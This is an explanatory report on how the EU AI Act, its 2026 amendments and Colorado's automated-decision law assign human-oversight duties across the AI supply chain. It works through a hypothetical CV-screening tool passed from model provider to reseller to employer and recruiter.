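# Human oversight as a shared duty across the AI value chain

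## Human oversight, the AI supply chain and the terms of the dispute

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system in use and step in to reduce the risk of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk, which are those in certain regulated products or in listed uses such as hiring.

Usually one firm trains an AI model, another builds a product on it, a third may sell the product, and a customer puts it to use. Each can make it easier or harder for the person using the product to notice and correct errors. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what each firm is responsible for, and researchers disagree about the answer.

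### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked out the definition after a 2025 seminar in Germany.

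Because oversight is "deliberate", an organisation has to assign it to someone and train that person for it. An employee who notices a strange result by chance is not overseeing the system. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting the system, passing a case to someone senior or retraining the model. In every case, the overseer (the individual who has the task) needs to understand that something is wrong and have enough control to change it.

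The definition also ties effectiveness to how much rarer or less severe harms become. The least demanding version of oversight requires a person to take over when the system fails. In a harder version, the person must find faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. In the hardest, the person and machine together must do better than either would alone. This requires the person to leave correct outputs unchanged, because needless overrides also do damage.

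*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes overseeing a decision process from being a step in it, which people often confuse. The test is what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could be made, the person is part of the process. If the system would carry on but the person could stop or change it, the person is in a position to oversee it. To count as an overseer, that person must also be prepared for the job and able to reduce the risks substantially. On this account, an employee who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is a necessary part of the process but not an overseer. One person can hold both positions, though Baum and Laux warn that working inside a process can make someone lose the distance needed to judge it.

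Checking single outputs is a different task from monitoring a system over time. Suppose a tool ranks 2,000 job applicants and places women slightly lower than men with similar records. A recruiter who opens one application sees a candidate in 140th place, which looks plausible. The pattern is visible only when somebody compares the rankings of the two groups.

Gaube and colleagues work through a hypothetical hiring case of this kind. Software trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower the score. A hiring manager gets a warning about an applicant's audio and can ignore that applicant's score. A technician monitors the scores of whole groups and can switch the scoring off. Gaube and colleagues call the manager's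 task real-time oversight and the technician's systemic oversight.

Whether a review happens before the decision takes effect matters more here than how often reviews happen. If an employer reviews rankings every Friday and sends rejections on Monday, the review can still prevent mistaken rejections that week. If the rejections go out on Thursday, the review can only help later applicants. Baum and Laux draw the line at the moment the decision takes effect.

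### The supply chain and a running example

The AI value chain, or supply chain, consists of all the organisations that contribute to an AI system, from suppliers of data and models to users. The Brussels think tank CERRE notes in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that current systems combine general-purpose models, cloud services and data from different companies, and keep changing after release.

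The AI Act assigns its duties to named roles. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six: providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. Debates about oversight focus mostly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A model provider is the provider of a general-purpose model, on which other firms build their systems. The six roles do not include cloud hosts or data suppliers by name, although either can affect how a system behaves.

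A CV-screening tool can serve as a running example. Firm A trains a general-purpose language model. Firm B builds the tool on that model, and reseller C sells it under B's name. Employer D buys the tool to rank job applicants. E, a recruiter at D, checks the rankings before D sends any invitations or rejections.

| Actor | Part in the example | Role | What the actor can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
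| A | Trains the general-purpose model | Model provider | The model's training and general behaviour |
| B | Builds the screening tool | Provider | The scoring method and what appears on the recruiter's screen |
| C | Resells the tool | Distributor | The manuals and support that reach the customer |
| D | Uses the tool to fill vacancies | Deployer | Who checks the rankings, with how much time and authority |
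| E | Checks the rankings | Overseer | Individual applications and their scores |

E holds the double position that Baum and Laux describe. No invitation goes out without E's approval. D also expects E to notice when the tool goes wrong, which requires E to judge the tool from outside.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while firms further down the chain know the setting better. D knows which qualifications a warehouse supervisor needs but cannot look inside the model, and A, which knows how the model was trained, may never have heard of D. A also could not have settled everything in advance, because some risks arise only once a model is used in a particular product and workplace.

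### Duty, accountability and liability

When a system harms someone, people who ask who was responsible may mean different things. They may be asking who had a duty to act beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes such a duty as an obligation to guard against a type of harm that comes with a person's role. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injury during an operation. In the example, D would fulfil such a duty before the tool ranks its first applicant, by choosing a competent recruiter and giving that recruiter enough time.

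Accountability comes afterwards. The political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a rejected applicant complains to an equality body and the body asks D how the ranking came about, D is being held to account in this sense.

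Baum and colleagues argue that a person can owe an explanation for a harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. The explanation may be a justification, which shows that the conduct was sound, or an excuse, which admits a fault but gives a reason why blame would be unfair. D might offer an excuse by saying that it should have checked for bias against part-time workers but had no reasonable way of knowing about the problem.

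Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm. A court could order D to pay the applicant even if D had broken no oversight rule, and D could break an oversight rule without harming anybody. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question from answerability. They write that responsibility is "not a pie", because two parties can each owe a full account of the same harm. Compensation for a given loss, however, is a limited sum, which the firms involved may have to split. The argument was built for a single person who delegates work to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input. Baum and colleagues say that it needs further work before it covers institutions, so it cannot be applied directly to A, B, C and D.

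### Two forms of oversight gap

An oversight gap can arise when an actor influences whether oversight works but has no duty to support it. Suppose another of A's customers discovers that the model marks down applicants who took parental leave, and tells A. With that information, B could more easily repair the tool and E would know what to look for. But CERRE (2025) found that the AI Act did not require providers of general-purpose models to share information about serious incidents with downstream firms, unless the model was powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". If A's model falls below that level, A can keep the discovery to itself without breaching that requirement.

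CERRE suggests that the omission may be deliberate, meant to limit the regulatory burden and leave responsibility with the parties that have better access to information. Almost every supplier influences oversight a little, so a law that gave each of them a duty would apply very widely. Whether a missing duty is a defect depends on how much influence the actor has and how burdensome the duty would be.

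A gap can also arise when an actor has a duty but lacks the means to carry it out. D tells E to check the rankings and to stop the tool if something looks wrong. The screen shows a name and a score but no reasons. E has one afternoon for 400 applications, never sees figures for whole groups, and has no permission to suspend the tool. Gaube and colleagues list what an overseer needs, including timely information, the ability to interpret it, the authority to act and a feasible way to intervene. E lacks most of these. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm, and that the overseer may become the scapegoat for failures by designers or managers.

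A single fault can involve both a missing duty and missing means. A knows about the parental-leave problem but has no duty to pass it on, while E has the task of catching it but no way to see it. A legislature can fix the missing duty by writing one, but giving E another duty would not supply the missing means. Somebody has to give E the information, time and authority, or the task has to go to someone who already has them.

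### Where the EU AI Act stands

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight practices, such as social scoring, that have been banned since February 2025. A ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, applies from 2 December 2026. The same page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, so B's tool is high-risk.

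The oversight duties are part of the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them. They are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble says the rules were postponed because technical standards and guidance were late, member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs.

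Systems already on the market have more time to comply. If B sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, C can keep selling that version afterwards, and the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only if B significantly changes its design. That could delay the oversight duties indefinitely for a private employer such as D. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change when a tool is built on a model that another firm keeps updating. CERRE identifies when a change creates new legal duties as one of the two central questions for the Act.

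### Four views on who should hold the duty

The postponement leaves time to debate how to assign the duty, and there are four main views. The first is that oversight should be divided by role, with each actor responsible for the part of the system it controls. The second is that developers should bear more of the duty, since they design the models and systems and know most about how they work. The third is that every actor that can affect oversight should have its own duty, regardless of what the others owe. The fourth is that naming an overseer should not be enough without evidence that the person can catch and stop errors.

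## What the EU AI Act requires of each actor, and where it requires nothing

Under the AI Act, the firm that builds a high-risk system must make human oversight possible, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people to do it. Resellers mostly have to check paperwork, suppliers must share some information, and several actors who affect oversight have no obligations. Lena Enqvist's *"Human oversight" in the EU artificial intelligence act: what, when and by whom?* (2023) raised the problem while the Act was still a draft. The question of "by whom" is still hard to answer. Article 3 of the final Act defines about seventy terms but does not define human oversight.

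The articles discussed here include the July 2026 changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that also postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes these changes as the first formal amendments since the Act was adopted in June 2024.

### Designing for oversight

The central rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including the interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the hiring example, this duty falls on B, which builds the screening tool on A's model.

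B can build a safeguard into the tool, such as a warning when it fails to read part of a CV. B can also identify a measure for the customer to carry out, such as a weekly comparison of men's and women's scores. Article 14(3) allows either or both, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. In both cases B chooses the measure before the tool goes on sale, and the article gives D, the employer, no say in that choice.

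Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
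- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

If the recruiter E sees a name and a score but no reasons, E will struggle to interpret the score, and B may have breached the article. B may also have to supply scores for whole groups, so that D can notice a bias against women. That depends on what is proportionate for a recruitment tool, and no court has ruled on it. B only has to help E stay aware of automation bias, and this awareness may do little about the causes of the bias.

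The Act leaves the form of oversight mostly open. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal publication In Principle, describes three models from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. A person can take part in every decision, monitor an automated process, or decide in general terms when and how to use the system. The article finds that the Act expressly requires a person in every decision for only one use, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act has no such rule for hiring. As far as Article 14 is concerned, B could design the tool so that E approves each invitation, or so that invitations go out automatically while someone at D monitors the overall figures.

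B must also write instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to state the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could put people's rights at risk, and the human oversight measures (text from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Several of D's own duties refer back to these instructions, so they carry more legal weight than an ordinary manual.

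After the sale, B must run a post-market monitoring system under Article 72. The Act defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience with the AI system in use, to find out quickly whether it needs correction. B depends on its customers for much of that experience.

### Staffing, monitoring and stopping

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists D's duties. D must take measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions, and it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

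The earlier example, in which E has one afternoon for 400 applications and no permission to suspend the tool, looks like a breach. Without that permission, E arguably lacks the necessary authority. A four-hour afternoon leaves 36 seconds per application, which is hard to call necessary support. But the Act does not define "support" or set a minimum time for review, so D could argue that 36 seconds is enough to check a score against a one-page CV.

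D must also look after its input data, as far as it controls them. B cannot know that D's job description for a warehouse supervisor is ten years old and still asks for a certificate that no longer exists. D is at fault if the tool ranks people by that certificate.

D must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, report to B so that B can do its own post-market monitoring. If D has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform B or the reseller C, as well as the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules on products). If there is a serious incident, D must tell B immediately, and then C and the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool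 could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

To find out whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, D would need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally stops it from processing. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. Article 10 requires B to examine its data sets for bias, but the Act requires D to check for differences across groups only if B's instructions call for it.

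### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. It covers all AI systems and already applies. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support the development of literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

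In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Commission and the member states must now help, for instance by publishing practical examples of how to comply.

The amendment did not change Article 26(2), which will require D to choose a competent and trained overseer. *In Principle* points out that the Act's preamble links competence to "an adequate level of AI literacy". But Article 26 will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the main provision in the Act that bears on E's training, and D can probably satisfy it by offering a short course, regardless of what E learns from it. After that, Article 4's softer duty will matter most for people around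 the overseer, such as a department head who reads E's shortlist without knowing how the tool produced it.

### Checks by importers and distributors

Before selling the tool, C, the distributor, must check that it bears the CE marking, which a provider uses to declare conformity with EU rules. C must also check that the tool comes with the declaration of conformity and instructions, that B has given its name and address, and that B has a quality management system. C does not have to judge whether the instructions are good or test the stop button.

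C must stop selling the tool if it has information that gives it reason to think the tool breaks the rules. It must also correct, withdraw or recall copies already sold, or make sure that someone else does. If ten customers tell C's support desk that the override function does not work, C has to act. But Article 24 does not require C to collect such complaints in one place or look for a pattern, so a reseller with a disorganised support desk may never learn enough to be obliged to act.

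If B were based outside the EU and C first placed the tool on the EU market, C would count as an importer. It would also have to confirm that B had completed the conformity assessment, drawn up the technical documentation and appointed an authorised representative in the EU. The representative must verify that the documents exist, keep copies for the authorities, and end the arrangement if it has reason to think that B is breaking the rules. These checks could catch a provider that skipped the procedure altogether, but they would rarely catch one that completed the paperwork for a tool that nobody can oversee in practice.

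### Model providers and other suppliers

*In Principle* notes that Article 14's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, not to models, so A, the model provider, does not have to make its model easy to oversee. Two other provisions apply to A, and both concern information.

Article 53(1)(b) requires A to give documentation to firms that build on its model. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, A must supply the specific items listed in an annex to the Act and any other information that downstream firms need for their own compliance. The list does not explicitly mention bias or discriminatory behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the disclosure rules too thin to support hands-on oversight of AI agents. A tool that only ranks CVs is simpler to oversee than an agent, but B has the same difficulty when it must explain a score that A's model produced. Article 53(2) exempts models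 released under free and open-source licences from the documentation duty, unless they pose a systemic risk.

The other provision, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, is Article 25(4). It requires B and its suppliers to set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that B needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies, which already included tools, services, components and processes. A therefore cannot refuse such an agreement, but its terms are negotiable, and A may have thousands of customers while B has only a few models to choose from. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms, but the sentence that allows this lists only tools, services, components and processes and omits models.

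Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through a case very close to B's. With a bank's software and compliance teams, they designed a checklist for a recruitment system that uses another firm's general-purpose model without training it further. The system extracts facts from a CV, converts them for comparison with the job description, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist. The outside model, which B cannot inspect, can take part in each of these steps. B would be responsible for showing that the whole system complies, while A would hold much of the technical evidence. Punzi and colleagues conclude that, without this information, the deployer may also struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. They did not measure how often deployers have this problem.

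Suppliers of smaller parts, such as a library that converts PDF files into text, must also have a written agreement with B, unless they make their tool publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Plenty of software depends on such libraries, and a conversion error in one of them could scramble the dates on every CV with two columns. The Act does not name hosting, so it is unclear whether cloud hosts are covered. Renting servers to B might count as supplying a service "used" in the system, in which case Article 25(4) would apply.

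### The duties side by side

In the table, "None" means that the articles discussed here contain no duty of that kind for that actor.

| Actor | Make oversight possible | Pass on information | Staff the oversight | Monitor, correct or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System provider (B) | Design the system for oversight (14) | Write instructions that include oversight measures (13) | None | Monitor after sale (72); correct, withdraw, disable or recall (20) |
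| Deployer (D) | None | Report risks and incidents; tell applicants about the tool (26) | Assign competent people and support them (26) | Monitor; suspend if there is a risk (26) |
| Importer | Check that the provider did the assessment (23) | Check that instructions are included; report risks (23) | None | Hold back a system that breaks the rules (23) |
| Distributor (C) | Check the CE marking (24) | Check that instructions are included; report risks (24) | None | Hold back, correct, withdraw or recall (24) |
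| Model provider (A) | None | Documentation (53(1)(b)); written agreement (25(4)) | None | None, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Tool or component supplier | None | Written agreement, unless the tool is free and open-source (25(4)) | None | None |
| Cloud host | None | Possibly a written agreement (25(4)) | None | None |
| Overseer (E) | None | None | None | None |
| Applicants | None | None | None | None |

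E's row is empty because the Act places no duties on overseers as individuals. E has to watch the tool because D, E's employer, assigned that task. If E approves every ranking without reading it, any breach of the Act is D's. D may, for example, have chosen someone without the necessary training or given E too little time.

A's empty cells matter more, because A's decisions affect every tool built on its model. There is little about oversight even for the most powerful models. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the code of practice for providers of these models treats loss of control as a risk to assess, and lists the ability to evade human oversight as one source of risk. The code offers little concrete guidance on handling this risk and does not cover emergency stops at the level of the model. One of the main disputes between the four views is whether model providers should have their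 own oversight duty.

The cells for hosts leave out a problem with records. B and D must each keep the tool's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Suppose the tool sends each CV to A's model over the internet, and the only record of the model's inputs and outputs is on A's servers or those of A's cloud host. B and D could both argue that the record is outside their control. E might then be unable to find out why the tool gave an applicant a low score, even though nobody in the chain had broken the rule on logs.

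Applicants have knowledge that would help in overseeing a hiring tool, though few people would want to make that oversight their duty. An applicant who could see what the tool extracted from a CV would spot a missing job faster than E would. D must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and Punzi and colleagues mention a separate right to an explanation of the decision under Article 86. But none of the articles in the table requires D to show applicants the extracted data or to pass their complaints on to E.

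### Following one fault through the chain

Suppose again that A's model marks down applicants who took parental leave. B has to examine its data for bias before selling the tool, but because B does not train A's model further, this requirement may cover only its test data. If the test CVs contain no career breaks, B will not find the bias, and the instructions will not mention it. C sees a CE marking and a set of instructions, so it sells the tool. E looks at applicants one at a time, so a parent ranked 140th does not stand out.

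After six months, an analyst at D notices that the tool rarely recommends people with a gap in their employment history. D has reason to believe that normal use of the tool may violate fundamental rights, so it must suspend its use of the tool and inform the authority and either B or C. If the pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination, D must treat it as a serious incident and tell B immediately.

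Article 20 then requires B to investigate the causes together with D, bring the tool into line with the rules or take it out of use, and inform C and, where applicable, its other customers. Up to this point the chain works reasonably well, because each step has a responsible firm and information passes from D to B and then to everyone else who uses B's tool.

B traces the fault to A's model, but Articles 20 and 26 do not require B or D to tell A. If B does tell A, another firm that screens applicants with the same model may still not hear about it. CERRE found that model providers had no duty to tell downstream firms about serious incidents unless the model posed a systemic risk. The catch-all part of Article 53(1)(b) might fill this gap. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it arguably requires model providers to assess and pass on some information about discrimination, because downstream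 firms need it to comply with their own duties. On that reading, A would have to warn its other customers in its documentation. The reading is plausible, since a firm cannot describe its tool's known risks if the model provider keeps them secret. But it rests on a general phrase, and A's lawyers could answer that the detailed list in the annex does not include bias.

### How a firm becomes the provider

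A firm can take on a provider's duties without building anything. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations.

If D puts its own name on the system, for example by renaming it "D Talent" on its careers page, D becomes the provider, though D and B can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

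The firm may make a substantial modification, meaning a change that B did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Connecting the tool to D's email server so that rejections go out before E has seen the ranking could count as one, if B's assessment assumed that a recruiter would approve each rejection.

The third situation is a change of purpose. If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, and the chatbot had not been classified as high-risk, the employer appears to become the provider of a high-risk system. A separate rule covers AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The product's manufacturer counts as the provider if the AI system carries the manufacturer's name.

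When the role moves, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to help its successor. The amended Article 25(2) spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

As a deployer, D receives instructions for use. If D puts its own name on the tool, it can ask B for the failure modes and for access to run its own tests, though trade secrets and intellectual property still limit what B must reveal.

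During the negotiations, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. In the final text, Article 25(2) still places these duties on whoever first put an AI *system* on the market. Article 25(4) does cover models, so a model provider must sign a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses its model, but Article 25(2) does not require it to supply information, technical access or other assistance.

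The original provider owes no help, however, if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. B cannot use this exception, because its tool was high-risk from the start. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can, but the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk complicate this. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft counts a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials point towards such uses.

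Under those guidelines, if the chatbot's provider has consistently excluded hiring, the small employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and gets no help from the chatbot's maker, because the exception applies. If the exclusion was inconsistent, the chatbot was high-risk all along, so its maker owes all of B's duties and the employer is only a deployer. The new list of items to hand over would therefore seldom help firms that repurpose a general-purpose system, unless the courts apply a stricter test for the exception than for the classification. It would be more useful to a firm that repurposes a narrow product whose maker never thought about hiring, such as software that sorts customer emails.

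### Must deployers carry out the measures that providers specify?

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures a provider specifies. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but think this general obligation "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the monitoring duty as passive observation, with use of the system suspended if a risk appears. The only explicit oversight duty they find is to choose competent people. If they are right, B could specify a weekly comparison of scores and D could ignore it without breaking any rule, as long as E was qualified.

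The wording of Article 26 is hard to reconcile with this. Under Article 26(1), D must ensure that it uses the tool "in accordance with the instructions for use accompanying the systems", and Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to contain the oversight measures. An employer that skips one of the measures is therefore not following the instructions. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". D can decide which recruiter makes the comparison and on which day, but the wording suggests that D cannot ignore the measures themselves. Article 26(1) also refers expressly to paragraph 3, which ties following the instructions to carrying out the oversight measures.

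Gardhouse and colleagues do not rely on these sentences. For the duty to follow instructions, they cite Article 13(1), which concerns how providers design their systems. They cite Article 26(3) only together with the requirement to appoint competent people.

In Principle shares their complaint about the drafting but reaches the opposite conclusion. It calls the lack of an express duty to apply oversight an essential defect of the Act, and it sets out the case for deployers fairly. Read literally, Article 26(2) might only settle who should oversee a system if the deployer decides to have oversight. The instructions might not mention oversight because the provider was careless. And the legislators wrote an explicit rule on human checks for remote biometric identification, so they could have written one for other systems but did not.

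Against this, In Principle relies on the link between Articles 26(1) and 13(3)(d) and on the purpose stated in the preamble. It adds that Article 27 requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight measures when they assess effects on fundamental rights. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a deployer could describe whatever it had chosen to do, and the article does not cover most private employers. The preamble adds only a little support, since its main passage on oversight is about how providers should design systems. The link between Articles 26(1) and 13(3)(d) is enough on its own. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, from the German engineering association VDE, also assumes that deployers have operational duties, but it attributes them to Article 14, which is about design.

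On the better reading, D must carry out the measures in B's instructions. D's duty therefore still depends on what B wrote, which is a problem close to the one Gardhouse and colleagues describe.

If the instructions tell D to compare the scores of men and women every week, and D does not, D is in breach. If they say only that "a person should review the results", D can give E one afternoon for 400 applications and claim to have followed them. A regulator would then have to argue that E lacked the necessary support or authority. If the instructions omit oversight, B has breached Article 13. D must still assign a competent overseer, at least on In Principle's reading of Article 26(2), but that person has no measures to apply, and the duty to monitor "on the basis of the instructions" requires little.

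B may ask too little of D to make its system easier to sell, or too much to avoid blame. Gardhouse and colleagues cite some software providers in the United States that have shifted risk management onto end users. Under Article 14(3), B may leave to D only measures that are appropriate for a deployer to implement. For example, B could ask D to compare scores between groups, but probably not to test A's model for hidden bias.

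The European Commission may clarify some of this in guidelines it is preparing on the obligations of providers and deployers and on responsibilities along the value chain. These guidelines would influence national authorities, but they would not decide the question. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that its own guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A case about D's duties is unlikely to reach the Court before those duties apply.

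## How other laws and standards assign oversight

Colorado's law on automated decisions, which covers hiring tools, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the AI Act's oversight duties for hiring apply in December 2027. The Colorado law gives duties to developers and deployers, and it relies more on human review after a decision than on monitoring during use. Europe's data protection law already applies, and its rule on automated decisions puts the duty on whoever controls the personal data. Frameworks from the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada are voluntary, and some of them address a wider range of organisations.

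### Who counts as a developer in Colorado

Colorado adopted a broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), which adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law's start. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the legislature dropped risk assessment programmes, impact assessments and a duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining provisions are mostly duties to disclose information, along with a right to human review.

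The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about a person's job, home, loan or similar opportunity. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. B's screening tool therefore falls under the law even though the recruiter, E, approves every invitation. The law has no exemption for small employers.

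Its definition of a developer includes anyone who develops, sells or licenses a covered tool, makes a component intended for one, or modifies a technology so that it becomes one. B is clearly a developer, and so is the reseller C, which is only a distributor under the AI Act. A, the model provider, is a developer if it marketed its model for such tools or agreed to that use in a contract.

A can fall outside the law, however, because a firm that makes a component is not a developer if someone builds the component into a covered tool without the firm's "actual knowledge". A model provider whose customers sign up online could stay outside the law by never asking what they build. Cloud hosts can stay outside it more easily, because the law's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes web hosting, data storage and databases.

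Developers must give deployers several kinds of information:

- the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review.

They must also notify deployers of material updates and of changes to the tool's limitations. If B discovers that its tool marks down applicants who took parental leave, B arguably has to tell the employer, D, within a reasonable time.

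A developer owes these duties to each deployer of a covered tool "developed by the developer". C did not develop the tool, and A developed only a component. On a literal reading, A and C could both be developers in law and still owe D no documents.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would partly remedy this. It introduces the "midstream developer", a firm that builds someone else's covered technology into its own product and supplies that product to others. Such a firm would have to obtain the upstream developer's documents and make them available to its customers, at least where those customers configure the product further before using it. The draft gives the example of a company that builds an application on outside language models, as B does. But if A does not count as a developer,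 it has no duty to write the documents, and B may have nothing to pass on.

### Human review after the decision

Colorado's law has no counterpart to Article 14 of the AI Act, so B does not have to build a stop function or a screen that helps E notice errors. B must write instructions for monitoring, but the law does not expressly require D to follow them, or to monitor the tool at all. In the EU, on the better reading of Article 26, D will have to do both.

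D's main duties are to the applicants. It must tell them that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. Rejected applicants can then have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review", which D must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law defines that review in some detail. D must designate a person with authority to approve, change or override the decision, and that person must:

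- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the CV itself;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This requirement is more specific than the AI Act's "necessary competence, training and authority", and a recruiter who sees only a name and a score could not meet it. But the review is required only once a rejected applicant asks for it. If no one asks, the tool can go on marking down parents without anyone at D breaching the duty to review.

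The August draft goes further by requiring that, where feasible, the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, so D would need someone other than E. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the reviewer could not use automated tools for help. D would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to record who the reviewer was, what evidence they had and why they upheld or changed the decision.

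On request, D would also have to give applicants their rank, their score and all the data about them that went into the tool. Applicants could then check the extracted data themselves, which the articles of the AI Act discussed earlier do not provide for.

In one of the draft's examples, a landlord declines to renew a lease because of a tool's prediction, even though the tenant has always paid the rent on time and has no violations. The reviewer suspects a malfunction, so the appropriate review is an audit of the tool. If the audit finds a fault, the landlord can correct the tool and repeat the decision, or have a person examine the evidence again. One complaint can so lead to a check of the whole system, although the draft's rule on human review does not require the landlord to reopen other tenants' cases.

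Much depends on what is "commercially reasonable". If D receives 400 applications, rejects 390, and one in ten of the rejected applicants asks for a half-hour review, D needs about 20 hours of a trained person's time for one vacancy. Under the draft, the relevant factors would include the harm, the cost and the employer's size, and D would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when the decision severely and irreversibly denies "a basic human need". Its examples treat housing as such a need but do not settle whether a job is one.

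These standards may still change. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027. It issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw cited human review as an example of the highest-impact obligations. The state had offered only a statement that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

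### Enforcement and fault in Colorado

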